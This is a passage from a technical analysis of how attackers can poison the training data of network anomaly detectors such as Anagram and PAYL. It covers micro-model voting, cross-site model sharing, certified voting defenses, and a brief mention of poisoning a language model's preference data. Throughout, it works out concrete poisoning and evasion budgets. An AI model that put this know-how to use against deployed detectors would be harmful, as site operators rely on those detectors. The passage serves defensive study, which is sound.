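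On the real traffic, the rule set the threshold at 0.35 for www1 and 0.02 for lists. With 100 equally weighted micro-models, content would need 65 approving votes on www1 and 98 on lists. This difference is hard to reconcile with the 2008 paper, which described the best thresholds as nearly the same for all its hosts.

Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues treat the height of the maximum as a measure of confidence. A high peak means that the micro-models separate normal from abnormal data well, while a low one means that *p*(*V*) stays close to the diagonal, perhaps because the slice length is wrong or the sensor is insensitive to differences in the data. They want the system to report low peaks to its operator, but they don't specify how low a peak must be to trigger a report.

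The height of the peak is an imperfect measure of separation, however. If every disputed packet scores 0.02, the peak is 0.98, although there is no second class to separate. If 20% of the disputed packets score 0.05 and 80% score 0.95, the two groups are far apart, but the peak is only 0.15. A high peak mainly shows that most disputed packets have low scores. The formula is also undefined if all the micro-models accept every packet, since it then divides zero by zero.

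### Automatic and hand-tuned settings

The table compares Anagram's results without sanitization, with the best settings found by hand, and with both settings chosen automatically.

| Settings | www1: detection | www1: false positives | lists: detection | lists: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sanitization | 0% | 0.07% | 0% | 0.04% |
| Hand-tuned | 100% | 0.10% | 100% | 0.10% |
| Automatic | 92.92% | 0.16% | 100% | 0.10% |

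On lists, automation did not worsen the results. On www1, the sensor missed seven of the 99 attack packets and produced about 460 more false alerts, an increase of roughly 60%. The sensor still performed far better than it did without sanitization.

The slice-length rule seems to have caused the missed packets. When Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues fixed the slices at one, three or six hours on www1 and automated only the threshold, detection stayed at 100%. When they automated only the slice length, it fell to 94.94% or 92.92%, depending on the threshold. The average length is unlikely to be the cause, because it lies between one and three hours, and both of those lengths worked. The uneven lengths or the positions of the boundaries may have mattered, but seven packets, possibly all from the same attack, are too few to tell.

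The comparison is also less independent than it looks because it reused the traffic and the four phpBB attacks from the earlier experiments, and Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues chose the cut-offs of 0.01 and 0.1 while working with this traffic. The study does not include the www host, where hand-tuned Anagram had its highest false positive rate. When they later recalculated the threshold continuously as new traffic arrived, it sometimes changed abruptly, and the resulting stricter models detected more attacks, raised more false alerts, or both.

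### Attacks on the calibration

Both rules take their settings from the traffic, so an attacker who can send traffic can influence those settings. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues did not test such an attack, but the formulas show how it could work.

The threshold is the easier target. In Ciocarlie's code, the first 20% of the data determines *V*, and the rest goes into the sanitized and abnormal models. On www1, the first fifth of a 100-hour batch would hold about 155,000 packets. Suppose the micro-models disagree about 3,000 of them, which have the scores from the example above, and an attacker has already placed an attack in 40% of the slices. The attack scores 0.60, so a threshold of 0.35 would remove it.

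The attacker now sends 1,000 more copies during the calibration period. This raises the number of disputed packets to 4,000. At *V* = 0.35, *p*(*V*) − *V* falls from 0.45 to 0.25, while at *V* = 0.60 it rises from 0.30 to about 0.33. The rule therefore picks 0.60, and the attack stays in the training data. The extra copies make up less than 1% of the traffic in that period. The peak is lower than before, but without a stated minimum it might not trigger a warning.

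An attacker can also lower the threshold to cause false alerts. Suppose 3,000 packets arrive during calibration, and the attacker adds 5,000 harmless ones that 99 of 100 micro-models accept. The maximum moves to *V* = 0.01, and the vote then removes any page that two or more micro-models flag. The peak rises from 0.45 to about 0.62, so the confidence measure improves even though the sensor gets worse.

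Manipulating the slice length takes more effort. If one window has an *L* of 1/3 and the other nine values are near zero, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the slice can't close until that window drops out of the latest ten, about 100 minutes later. To produce this value, an attacker must send half as many new n-grams as the slice has already collected. On a quiet host like lists, 300 full-sized packets of random bytes would probably be enough. Each repetition takes more traffic, because the new n-grams must be half of a total that includes the earlier bursts. But repeating the attack leaves the site with fewer and longer slices, so a short attack affects a larger share of them.

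Even without such interference, the *p*(*V*) − *V* rule doesn't address the vote's main security requirement, which is that any one attack poisons less than a fraction 1 − *V* of the micro-models. The number poisoned depends on how persistent the attacker is, which the rule doesn't account for. A site could at least cap *V* based on the longest attack it expects to go unnoticed, and use the rule to choose only among values below that cap.

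Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues concede that their method can't distinguish legitimate change from an attack that slowly pollutes most of the micro-models. They note that the attacker would have to know the system's parameters, guess them, or find them by trial and error. But an attacker can learn enough about the slice lengths from the published code, which never closes a slice before ten windows have passed. Sending one packet every 100 minutes, or about 180 packets in 300 hours, will therefore reach every slice.

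## Poison that appears in most time slices

The vote removes an attack because most micro-models were trained on data without it. An attacker can get the same attack into most of the models' training data by sending it throughout most of the training period, which takes very little traffic.

### The attacker's budget

Content survives the vote if at least a share 1 − *V* of equally weighted micro-models accept it. To poison the site's final model, it must also appear in the data used to build that model. In Cretu and colleagues' setup, that data is the 100-hour batch after the one that trained the micro-models, so the attacker has to send at least one more packet during those 100 hours.

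The table shows what this requires for 100 three-hour slices with fixed boundaries. It assumes that one packet is enough to poison a micro-model, and that every micro-model trained on a slice without the attack flags the attack. At the test period's rate, www1 would have received about 2.3 million packets in 300 hours.

| *V* | Slices the attack must reach | Minimum share of www1's traffic | Longest attack that the vote always removes |
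|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 55 | 0.0024% | 159 hours |
| 0.35 | 65 | 0.0028% | 189 hours |
| 0.15 | 85 | 0.0037% | 249 hours |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.0043% | 291 hours |

An attacker who doesn't know the threshold can send one packet in each of the 100 slices, which is only about 0.004% of www1's traffic and about 0.13% of the traffic on the quieter lists host.

The last column follows from the slice boundaries. An attack that lasts 189 hours touches at most 64 slices, which is one too few at *V* = 0.35, no matter how many packets it contains. The attacker therefore mainly needs time. A stricter threshold requires at most 44 more packets, but it can increase the time needed from less than seven days to twelve.

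Some attacks will meet this condition even when the attacker isn't trying to poison a sensor. If a scanner tries the same exploit on every server it can find, and returns every two hours, its traffic will appear in every slice.

Weighted voting can further reduce the number of slices the attacker must poison. In the earlier example of 50 busy daytime slices and 50 quiet night slices, the attacker needs only 37 daytime slices at *V* = 0.35, because the daytime slices carry two thirds of the total weight.

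One packet per slice is enough against Anagram, but PAYL's frequencies are harder to shift. In the earlier example, attacks had to make up one in ten training packets to bring a byte's contribution to the score down from 20 to 3. If each slice contains 1,000 legitimate packets of the same length as the attack, the attacker needs about 110 packets per slice, or 11,000 across 100 slices. An attacker who picks a length that the site rarely receives might need far fewer.

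### One attack in every slice

Cretu and colleagues tested this weakness in 2008. They inserted a packet from the mirela attack on phpBB into the training data of every micro-model and into the batch from which they built the sanitized model. They used the Anagram sensor with weighted voting and a threshold of 0.35.

| Rate | Sanitized model | www1 | www | lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Without poison | 100% | 100% | 100% |
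| | With poison | 29.29% | 38.27% | 35.80% |
| False positive | Without poison | 0.13% | 0.26% | 0.10% |
| | With poison | 0.10% | 0.26% | 0.10% |

The false positive rate stayed the same on two hosts and fell slightly on the third, so an operator who watched only the number of false alerts would have had no reason to worry.

The poison also seems to have hidden attacks other than mirela. In a related experiment, Cretu and colleagues poisoned each host with each of the four phpBB attacks in turn. Average detection was 44.94% on www1, 51.78% on www and 47.53% on lists. If each attack had hidden only its own packets, the sensor would have missed each test packet in at most one of the four runs, so the average miss rate would have been at most 25%. The actual rates were between 48% and 55%. The four attacks probably share commands or other text, so training on one also led the sensor to accept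 packets from the others as normal.

Cretu and colleagues tested only an attack that reaches every slice. At *V* = 0.35, the attack should also succeed with about two thirds of the voting weight and fail just below that share, but they did not check this.

### Why varied shellcode failed to poison the model

They also tried a polymorphic attack, which changes its bytes in each copy to evade signatures. They used a program called CLET to generate 2,100 versions of shellcode, the machine code that an exploit makes its victim run. They put 20 versions in each of the 100 www1 slices and the last 100 in the batch for the sanitized model.

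This put 20 poison samples in every slice, but it didn't work. Every micro-model flagged all 100 samples in the final batch. On average, 82% of a sample's n-grams were new to the micro-models, above Anagram's 40% alarm threshold. The sanitized model performed exactly as it did without the shellcode.

Anagram learns exact runs of bytes, so training on 20 versions of the shellcode does little to help it recognize the next one. An attacker who wants to poison the model has to repeat the same bytes, which polymorphic code is designed to avoid.

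Ciocarlie concludes that local sanitization can handle continuous polymorphic attacks, but the test doesn't support a claim that broad because its samples contained only shellcode. A real attack packet also contains the request that triggers the vulnerability, and much of that request may be the same in every copy. If a share *c* of the packet's n-grams never changes and every micro-model has learned them, the packet scores about 0.82 × (1 − *c*). Once *c* exceeds roughly 51%, the score falls below 0.4 and the micro-models accept the packet. A polymorphic attack with a long fixed request and short shellcode could therefore still poison the model.

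### Dividing the data by time, at random or by content

A site could instead divide its training data by assigning packets to subsets at random or with a hash function, which always sends identical packets to the same subset. The table shows the share of 100 micro-models that would receive at least one copy of an attack under each method, and compares it with the share for a popular legitimate page.

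| Division | 100 attack copies within one slice | 100 attack copies, one per slice | A page requested 1,000 times, evenly over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time slices | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Random subsets | about 63% | about 63% | about 100% |
| Hash of the content | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The 63% figure is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, the chance that a given subset receives at least one of 100 randomly assigned copies. Random subsets remove the protection against bursts and add little protection against a patient attacker, who can reach the remaining subsets by sending a few hundred more packets.

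Hashing by content puts all identical copies of an attack in one subset, but it does the same with identical legitimate requests. If every request for the home page is identical, only one micro-model trains on them, and the other 99 can score them only by the n-grams they share with other requests. The vote is therefore likely to remove more normal traffic from sites where more of that traffic is exact repeats.

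It is also easy to evade. Changing one byte in a packet changes at most five of its 5-grams, which would barely affect Anagram, but the packet will usually go to a different subset. Even if the site keeps its hash function secret, about 104 such copies would reach, on average, 65 of the 100 subsets.

Hashing the sender's address might suit network traffic better. Requests for a popular page come from many addresses, so they would appear in most subsets, while packets from an attacker with a single address would appear in only one. A botnet with a few hundred addresses would still defeat this defense, but using one takes more effort than sending 100 packets from one machine. The Columbia experiments did not include this method.

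### What certified voting defenses guarantee

Researchers have since developed voting defenses that come with proofs. A poisoning certificate is a guarantee that no attack below a certain size can change a model's answer on a particular item. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, hash labeled training samples into *k* subsets, train a classifier on each, and let the classifiers vote on every new item. Inserting or deleting one sample changes only one subset, so it can change at most one vote, which reduces the winner's lead by at most two. Ignoring ties, if the winning class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the answer is safe against up to

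$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions. A vote of 80 to 20 can therefore withstand 30, and no certificate can exceed *k*/2.

Levine and Feizi divided MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, into 3,000 subsets and certified at least half of the test images against 509 insertions or deletions, about 0.85% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, their best result was nine insertions or deletions. Using more subsets raises the maximum number of changes that can be certified but leaves each classifier with less training data. With CIFAR-10 divided into 1,000 subsets, accuracy was only 44.52% even without an attack.

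The counting argument itself doesn't need labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to data whose items depend on one another. The main condition is that an item's subset must not depend on any other item an attacker could have poisoned. If one poisoned item can affect up to *d* subsets, the number of tolerable changes shrinks by a factor of *d*.

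Fixed three-hour slices satisfy this condition because a packet's slice depends only on when it arrived. The automatic slice lengths of Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues do not, because a burst of new content can delay the end of one slice and shift all later boundaries. A single attack could therefore affect many micro-models. Weighted voting causes a different problem, since an attacker can increase a poisoned slice's weight by filling it with packets.

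Even with fixed slices and equal weights, a certificate is less informative about an anomaly sensor than about an image classifier. It guarantees that an answer is stable, which is useful only if the answer is right. Levine and Feizi can check whether it is right because their test images have labels. If persistent poison has already caused 90 of 100 micro-models to accept an attack, the certificate would show that this wrong answer is very stable.

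The guarantee also covers only a group of models that votes on new items, not the single sanitized model that Cretu and colleagues train after the vote. Finally, Levine and Feizi treat the training data as a set, in which 100 identical copies count as one sample. The micro-model vote relies on repetition to recognize normal traffic, so it can't ignore duplicates.

A site could keep the micro-models and let them vote on live traffic. The certificate would then apply directly, but every packet would have to pass through 100 models, and an attacker who poisoned enough time slices would still control the vote.

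More recent work relaxes the assumption that a single bad sample is enough to change a vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many changed labels each classifier can withstand. On CIFAR-10, this method certified 26.5% more label changes (in the median) with ten subsets than the older method did with 1,000. The assumption is correct for Anagram, because one packet is enough to change the vote. A similar calculation for PAYL might give a better guarantee, since it often takes many packets to shift its averages. But the existing method covers only changed labels and assumes that the unlabeled data is trustworthy, and in network traffic an attacker poisons the unlabeled data.

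Voting can also work better in practice than certificates suggest. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes an attack that poisoned 10% of a language model's preference data (examples of which answers people prefer). For one target topic, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.49% against a vote of 20. With that much poison, all 20 models probably had some in their training data. The vote still helped, presumably because the small amount in each model's data was not enough to change most of them.

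### Measuring an attack by how long it lasts

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) measures attacks by time instead of by the number of samples. An attack's earliness is the time from its first poisoned sample to the end of data collection, and its duration is the time from its first poisoned sample to its last. The attacker may insert or remove any number of samples within that period. The main assumption is that the attacker can't forge the date a sample became available.

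Their defense trains a new classifier in each period and lets the latest ones vote. They tested it on about 192,000 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which the classifiers had to sort into 41 categories. With 24 monthly classifiers, it provably protected a sizable share of the test headlines against attacks that had started up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that had lasted up to 6 to 9 months. (The task was hard even without poison, with a baseline accuracy of 54%.)

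This is the closest formal counterpart to micro-models, and its assumption about dates suits network traffic well. The site's own clock records when each packet arrives, so an attacker who starts today can't put packets into last week's slices. The 189-hour limit in the budget table is the same type of guarantee. It requires no labels, but micro-models trained on slices without the attack must flag it, and a site can't verify this for unknown attacks.

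Wang and Feizi's measure can be stricter than this vote requires. Two attack packets sent ten days apart have a duration of ten days, but they appear in only two slices.

The theorems can also give a minimum length for an attack on data that may already contain poison. Suppose all 100 micro-models accept some content at *V* = 0.35. If the content survived only because of an attack, that attack must have changed the votes of at least 36 micro-models, and so lasted more than 102 hours. An investigator could use this minimum to decide how far back to look.

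A longer training record gives more protection. With 90 days of three-hour slices and a threshold of 0.35, an attack would have to continue for more than 58 days to pass the vote. But a new legitimate page that doesn't resemble the site's older content would also have to appear for that long, because the vote treats both the same way. In the headline data, the content changed so quickly that classifiers trained on only the latest month were the most accurate on average. A very long record is unsuitable for a site whose traffic changes that fast.

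A training record of any finite length is vulnerable to an attacker who never stops poisoning the data. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who watches the model as it learns and poisons each new item with a fixed probability, indefinitely. One of its examples is estimating an average, which doesn't require labels.

In its simplest form, their estimate moves a small, fixed fraction of the way toward each new item. If a share ε of the items are poison, and none lies further than *R* from the true average, the long-run expected error is at most ε*R*. For example, if 1% of the items are poison and lie 20 standard deviations away, the expected shift is at most 0.2 standard deviations. A bound like this could help a sensor such as PAYL, although PAYL also uses standard deviations, which the poison would inflate. It doesn't help Anagram,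 which doesn't use averages. A small error in an average also doesn't guarantee that the sensor will flag a particular attack.

### Checks that a site can run on its own

Cretu and colleagues considered two monitoring tools for the shadow sensor, the instrumented copy of the server that checks suspect packets. STEM adds an overhead of 4,400% when monitoring a whole application such as the Apache web server, while the lighter DYBOC adds at least 20%. They combined these published figures with their own false positive rates instead of measuring the overhead on their own traffic. With DYBOC, the average request would take at most about 2% longer for either sanitized sensor on any of the three hosts.

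In normal operation, however, the shadow sensor receives only flagged packets, so it never receives an attack that the anomaly sensor has learned as normal.

Ciocarlie suggests random spot checks of the training data. The site sends a small random sample to the shadow sensor. If this reveals an attack, the site rebuilds the micro-models without similar packets, so it must store the original traffic. Ciocarlie assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the settings and so sends the attack as often as possible.

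Such an attacker is easy to catch. If the site checks 0.1% of packets, about the false positive rate of sanitized Anagram on www1, it will almost certainly find at least one of 10,000 copies. But it has less than a 10% chance of finding any of 100 copies. To raise that chance to 95%, it would have to check about 3% of all packets. With STEM, that would take about 1.3 times as much processing as serving all the traffic normally.

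With DYBOC, the site could check all of its training traffic by adding about a fifth to the server's normal processing. But the shadow sensor would still miss some classes of attack, and keeping its data synchronized with the real server's is even harder when the sensor checks packets weeks after they arrived.

Ciocarlie recommends active learning against an attacker who knows the slice length and sends the attack at the same rate as normal traffic. In active learning, a program requests labels only for the items it is least certain about. Here the shadow sensor would supply the labels. If uncertainty means a score close to the vote threshold, this would catch an attack that reaches exactly 65 of 100 slices and scores 0.35. But the attacker can send 35 more packets to reach every slice, which lowers the score to zero. Every micro-model then votes that the attack is normal, so the program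 would not request a label for it. Ciocarlie also suggests watching for suspicious source addresses, but leaves exploring all these local remedies fully to future work.

Another option is to test the finished sensor on a collection of known attacks, an idea Ciocarlie attributes to Barreno and colleagues. If the sensor accepts unusually many of them, its training data is probably poisoned. Ciocarlie rejects the test because it requires labeled data and might miss new attacks. Those are fair reasons not to rely on it alone, but it would take little effort as an additional check. It would have exposed the mirela poisoning if the collection had included mirela.

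Ciocarlie implemented only one local filter, which removes requests that drew an error response. It cut false alerts from 181 to 120. To recognize errors, a program first crawls the website and requests altered addresses to collect examples of its error pages, then compares the server's responses with these examples. On www1, about 6% of responses over a 24-hour period were errors. Ciocarlie did not test the filter against persistent poison.

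Filtering out requests that return error pages would remove some of the poison. If an attack targets forum software that the site doesn't have, the server will probably return a "File Not Found" page, and the filter will discard the request. But the filter is least reliable on a server that is vulnerable to the attack, which is also where the attack is most dangerous.

Poison can also consist of attack bytes that do no harm, because Anagram learns which bytes occur in a packet regardless of what the server does with them. An attacker could place these bytes in a search query that produces an ordinary results page. The error filter would keep the request, and the shadow sensor would correctly report that nothing bad happened. The query's n-grams would still enter the model, and repeating the query in every slice would get them through the vote. A site would have trouble telling such a query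 from a popular search using only its own traffic, which is why Cretu and colleagues looked to other sites for help.

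## Sharing models of abnormal traffic between sites

An attack that arrives in every time slice looks like normal traffic to the site that receives it, just as requests for a popular page do. Another site may have received the same attack only once or twice, in which case voting at that site probably put the packets into its abnormal model. In cross-sanitization, sites exchange their abnormal models, and each site uses the ones it receives to clean its own model of normal traffic.

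In 2008, Cretu and colleagues proposed that sites share models of abnormal traffic to defend against persistent poisoning of their training data. They adapted the idea from JAM, an earlier fraud-detection project in which banks shared models of fraudulent transactions.

### Why sites exchange abnormal models

A model of normal traffic describes one site's pages and users, so it is of little use at other sites. But an attack on phpBB contains much the same bytes on every server it reaches.

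Measurements by Boggs and colleagues support this. They compared models from web servers at Columbia and George Mason University by calculating the share of all set bits that were set in both Bloom filters. The two sites' normal models shared 3% of their bits, and their abnormal models shared 10%. Models of the same site from different times shared roughly 40% to 50%. Boggs and colleagues think most of the overlap between abnormal models comes from attacks. Some of it must come from rare but harmless requests, though, such as those from the Microsoft Office plug-in, which looked abnormal at every site.

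Exchanging abnormal models is also safer than exchanging normal ones, because a site that added another site's normal model to its own would start to accept any attack that the other site had learned. Removing content from an Anagram model can only raise the scores of new packets, so a bad abnormal model may cause false alerts but can't hide an attack. This isn't true of PAYL, because removing legitimate packets increases the share of attack packets among those that remain.

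### Subtracting features or retesting packets

In direct differencing, a site deletes from its sanitized model every feature that also appears in another site's abnormal model:

$$M_{\text{cross}} = M_{\text{san}} - \bigcup_i \left(M_{\text{abn},i} \cap M_{\text{san}}\right)$$

$M_{\text{san}}$ is the site's own sanitized model, and $M_{\text{abn},i}$ is the abnormal model from peer *i*. For Anagram, the features are n-grams. Suppose persistent poisoning has added the command `./criman` to site A's sanitized model, and site B has the same command in its abnormal model. Site A deletes the command's four 5-grams from its sanitized model, and the command's score rises from 0 back to 1.

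But B's abnormal model also contains n-grams from rare legitimate pages. If one of those pages mentions a seminar, and A has a popular seminar calendar, A loses `semin`, `emina` and `minar` as well.

Direct differencing needs models that a program can subtract from each other. PAYL's averages don't allow this, so Cretu and colleagues also describe indirect differencing, which filters packets instead. The site takes the packets it accepted for training its sanitized model and tests each one against every peer's abnormal model. It moves any packet that fits one of those models to the abnormal set, then retrains the sensor on the rest. In principle this method works with many kinds of sensor, but the experiments used only Anagram.

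A packet fits an abnormal model if at most 60% of its n-grams are missing from that model, so sharing one word with the model is no longer enough for a match. Cretu and colleagues chose 0.6 as the complement of Anagram's usual threshold of 0.4, and found that 0.5 would also have detected the poisoned data.

The rule also has a weakness that direct differencing doesn't have. Suppose a poison packet has 1,000 n-grams, of which 300 come from the attack and 700 from the target's own popular pages. If the peers' abnormal models contain only the 300 attack n-grams, 70% of the packet's n-grams are missing from those models. The packet therefore stays in the training data, and the sensor learns the attack n-grams.

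### Results on three hosts

Cretu and colleagues treated their three Columbia hosts as three sites. They started from the previous section's four-attack poisoning runs, poisoned one host at a time, and assumed that the other two had caught the attack and added it to their abnormal models. The table shows averages over the four attacks. The number of n-grams removed is the difference between the model sizes in the paper.

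| Measure | Model | www1 | www | lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Poisoned | 44.94% | 51.78% | 47.53% |
| | After direct differencing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | After indirect differencing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate | Poisoned | 0.10% | 0.27% | 0.25% |
| | After direct differencing | 0.24% | 0.71% | 0.48% |
| | After indirect differencing | 0.10% | 0.26% | 0.10% |
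| N-grams removed | Direct | 64,777 | 44,180 | 6,655 |
| | Indirect | 231 | 201 | 179 |
| Time | Direct | 14 s | 26 s | 17 s |
| | Indirect | 1,967 s | 1,732 s | 686 s |

Both methods restored full detection, but direct differencing more than doubled the false positive rate on www1 and www. On www, the rates imply an increase from about 1,800 false alerts in 100 hours to about 4,700. (Ciocarlie gives slightly different rates for what seems to be the same experiment, including 0.16% for lists after direct differencing, but the pattern is the same.)

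The model sizes show why. Indirect differencing removed about 200 n-grams from each model, roughly as many as a few attack packets might contain. Direct differencing removed 280 times as many from www1, so nearly all of those were probably legitimate. The abnormal models of www and lists together contained at most about 205,000 distinct n-grams, and about a third of these were part of normal traffic on www1.

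Indirect differencing took up to 33 minutes, which is not much for a model built from 100 hours of traffic. Storage is a bigger problem than time, because the site has to keep the packets to retest them. A site that discards its traffic after training can only use the direct method.

The 100% detection rate follows largely from the experiment's design. All four attacks had reached all three hosts, which belonged to the same department, and the peers' abnormal models contained the poison by assumption. The experiment therefore tests whether a site can remove an attack that a peer has already caught, but not how often a peer will have caught it.

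### Poison that no peer has caught

A peer can help only if it received the attack and its own vote rejected the attack. The table applies this condition to three situations in which site A has already learned the attack.

| The same attack at the other sites | What their abnormal models contain | Can site A remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| In a few slices at one site or more | The attack | Yes |
| At no other site | Nothing related to the attack | No |
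| In most slices at every site | Nothing related to the attack | No |

Cretu and colleagues concentrate on the last row. They argue that to blind every sensor, an attacker would have to identify all the members of the group and poison them over the same period. Because this is difficult, they expect a targeted attack to be missing from some sites, and conclude that in a large enough group, some sites will have seen the attack without learning it.

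The conclusion doesn't follow, because a site that never received the attack can't have added it to its abnormal model. An attacker who wants to get into one site can attack only that site and not the other members. This also takes the fewest packets, about 100 against Anagram.

Cross-sanitization is more useful when the attack is already in circulation. Suppose each peer independently has a 10% chance of having caught it. A site then needs 22 peers for a 90% chance that at least one can help. If the attacker has sent it to no other site, adding peers does not help.

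The method can also remove some poison that local checks miss. An attacker can hide attack bytes in a harmless search query, which the shadow sensor would correctly report as harmless. If a peer has caught the real attack, its abnormal model contains those bytes, and site A can delete them even if the query did no harm on A's server.

### Matching alerts between universities

The eleven weeks of traffic that Boggs and colleagues recorded in 2010 partly show how often different sites receive the same attacks. They studied sharing alerts between sites to detect widespread attacks and discard false alarms. They injected no poison, so they didn't test recovery from poisoning. Their sensors did use abnormal models from other sites to keep repeated attacks out of the training data, but the study doesn't report what difference this made.

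When a sensor at one site flags a request, the system compares the request with alerts from the other sites. Two alerts match if at least 80% of the n-grams of one appear in the other and their lengths are similar. The system reports matching alerts as attacks and ignores those without a match. The idea is that a rare legitimate request usually occurs at only one site, while attackers try the same exploit at many sites.

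Matching cut the Columbia sensor's new distinct alerts from an average of 82.84 a day to 3.87. The totals for the same eight-week run work out to between six and eight new distinct matches a day, perhaps because similar alerts were grouped differently in the two counts, but even at that rate the reduction is at least tenfold. Part of the reduction comes from discarding alerts for attacks that reach only one site, which Boggs and colleagues explicitly leave to other defenses. Cross-sanitization has no remedy for these attacks either.

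They report false positives for 0.03% of the requests that contained user input. This low rate depends on a learning week, in which the system recorded every match and ignored that content afterwards. Most false matches came repeatedly from the same few sources, as the group had predicted in a 2010 study. In the eight-week run, the learning week reduced false alerts from 46,653 to 362. Without it, the false positive rate over all eleven weeks would have been roughly 2%.

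An attacker can also use the learning week to teach the system to ignore an attack. The attack can fail that week because the server doesn't yet run the vulnerable program, then succeed months later, after someone has installed it, because the system ignores the attack. This is a counterexample to the argument by Boggs and colleagues that the learning week does no lasting harm, since any attack the system learns to ignore would already have compromised the server.

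In December, Boggs and colleagues added a third server, from George Mason's computer science department. This raised the number of distinct attacks detected from 80 to 89, but the new server was also involved in 1,006 of the 1,031 false alerts. Requiring a match at all three servers left no false alerts after the learning week, but reduced the number of distinct attacks detected to eight. A larger group might be able to require three matches without losing so many attacks, but three servers are too few to tell.

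The delay between sites also affects cross-sanitization. Attacks that appeared at both Columbia and the main George Mason server took an average of 10.5 days to get from one to the other in October and November, and 3.8 days in December. Boggs and colleagues see this as useful warning time for the second site. But if a site has already trained on an attack, its peers' abnormal models may not include that attack until a week or more later. The site would have to repeat the exchange regularly and, for indirect differencing, keep its old traffic.

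### What a Bloom filter hides

Web requests can contain names, search terms and other private information, so sites may not want to share them. Boggs and colleagues sent each alert as a Bloom filter of its 5-grams. To test whether a local alert matches one from another site, the comparison program looks up the local alert's 5-grams in the other site's filter. Each alert took about 2 KB, and the exchange used less than one kilobit per second per site.

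They cite earlier work that found it infeasible to extract the content from such a filter. That seems too optimistic for the simplified text in their study, at least if the person trying belongs to the group and so knows the hash functions. Removing digits and capitals leaves about 60 characters, which gives 60<sup>5</sup>, or about 780 million, possible 5-grams. At a million lookups per second, a program could test them all in 13 minutes.

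Suppose the filter has 16,384 bits (2 KB) and three hash functions, and represents a request of 40 characters. The program would find the request's 36 n-grams and about 220 false ones. Neighboring n-grams overlap by four characters, so the real ones link up into readable text, and the false ones almost never fit. The sites also exchange the length of the original request, which helps confirm the result.

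Hash functions with a secret key would stop outsiders from doing this, but not other members. An abnormal model is harder to decode because it mixes n-grams from many requests, but a member could still check whether it contains the n-grams of a particular name.

Bloom filters also complicate direct differencing because different n-grams can share bits, so clearing one n-gram's bits may delete others. A simple solution is to leave the site's own filter unchanged and store the peers' filters alongside it. The sensor treats an n-gram as known only if the site's filter contains it and no peer's filter does.

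### A hostile or compromised member

Ciocarlie assumes that the sites fully trust each other. Cretu and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile site could exploit the exchange and that an attacker could take over an honest site, but they treat defenses against these threats as out of scope.

The danger is that both methods combine the abnormal models so that the site removes anything even one peer calls abnormal, however many others disagree. A 500-byte request contains 496 5-grams, and Anagram flags it if 199 or more are unknown. Browsers send much of the same header text with every request, so a hostile peer could list 199 5-grams from that text as abnormal. After direct differencing, the site would flag every 500-byte request that contained them.

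Indirect differencing is no safer here. The same 199 n-grams make up just over 40% of the request, so the request fits the hostile model and the site drops it from the training data. A peer could also send a Bloom filter with every bit set to one, which appears to contain every possible n-gram. The site would then discard all its training data.

An attacker doesn't need to join the group. Suppose site A has a popular page, and the attacker sends site B a single one-packet request full of text from requests for that page. The text is unfamiliar at B, so B's vote puts it into the abnormal model. B honestly passes that model to A, and A then removes its own page's traffic from what it treats as normal. Cretu and colleagues do not discuss this attack, but it follows from their rules.

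One remedy is to remove content only if at least two peers call it abnormal. This protects against a single hostile member but makes real attacks harder to remove. If each peer has a 10% chance of having caught an attack, a site needs 38 peers for a 90% chance that at least two have caught it, compared with 22 for a 90% chance that at least one has. The rule does little against the outsider, who can send the same packet to two sites almost as easily as to one.

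Cretu and colleagues suggest using the shadow sensor when the local model and a peer's model disagree about a packet. This would protect site A's popular page, because the shadow sensor would find nothing wrong with it. But it would also clear the harmless query with attack bytes, where the peers' information is especially valuable.

A site could also limit how much of its model its peers may delete. In the 2008 experiment, indirect differencing removed about 0.02% of the n-grams on www1 and www, and 0.4% on lists. If a site stopped and called an operator at 1%, it would have accepted all of those changes. It would notice any attempt to delete most of its model, but not the deletion of one page.

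A large organization with several distinct servers may be able to avoid some of the trust problem by exchanging models internally. It might still get much of the benefit, because the two George Mason servers' models, both normal and abnormal, were no more similar to each other than to the Columbia server's. An outsider could still plant text at one server to delete it at another.

### Poisoning in federated intrusion detection

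Recent research on collaboration mostly uses federated learning, in which each site (or client) trains a model on its own traffic and sends only that model to a coordinator, which combines the models into a shared detector. A poisoned client can therefore influence what every site accepts as normal. Sharing models of abnormal traffic is safer in this respect because they are used only to remove content from what a site accepts as normal.

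Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, tested a group of three clients on CICIDS2017, a labeled set of network traffic. One client flipped 60% of its training labels. That client's accuracy fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, while the combined detector's accuracy stayed stable without any defense. Muallem and colleagues suggest that a coordinator could identify a malicious client by this drop in performance.

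That result is encouraging for crude attacks but is weak evidence about careful ones. Flipping most of the labels makes a model worse overall, and labeled data can reveal the damage. Teaching a detector to accept one rare attack barely changes its accuracy, and an anomaly sensor trained on unlabeled traffic has no accuracy figure to monitor. The combined detector also pooled decision trees from all the clients. Muallem and colleagues leave the more common method, averaging the numerical parameters of the clients' models, to future work.

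Kamiguchi and Nishio (2026), in *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation*, study a problem much closer to that of PAYL and Anagram, because the clients in their system train on unlabeled data that contains attacks. They exploit federated learning's tendency to underrepresent data that only a few clients have, which is usually a weakness. If malware has infected only a few clients, its traffic has little influence on the shared model. The coordinator also measures how far each client's model is from a global reference and uses that distance to select contributions.

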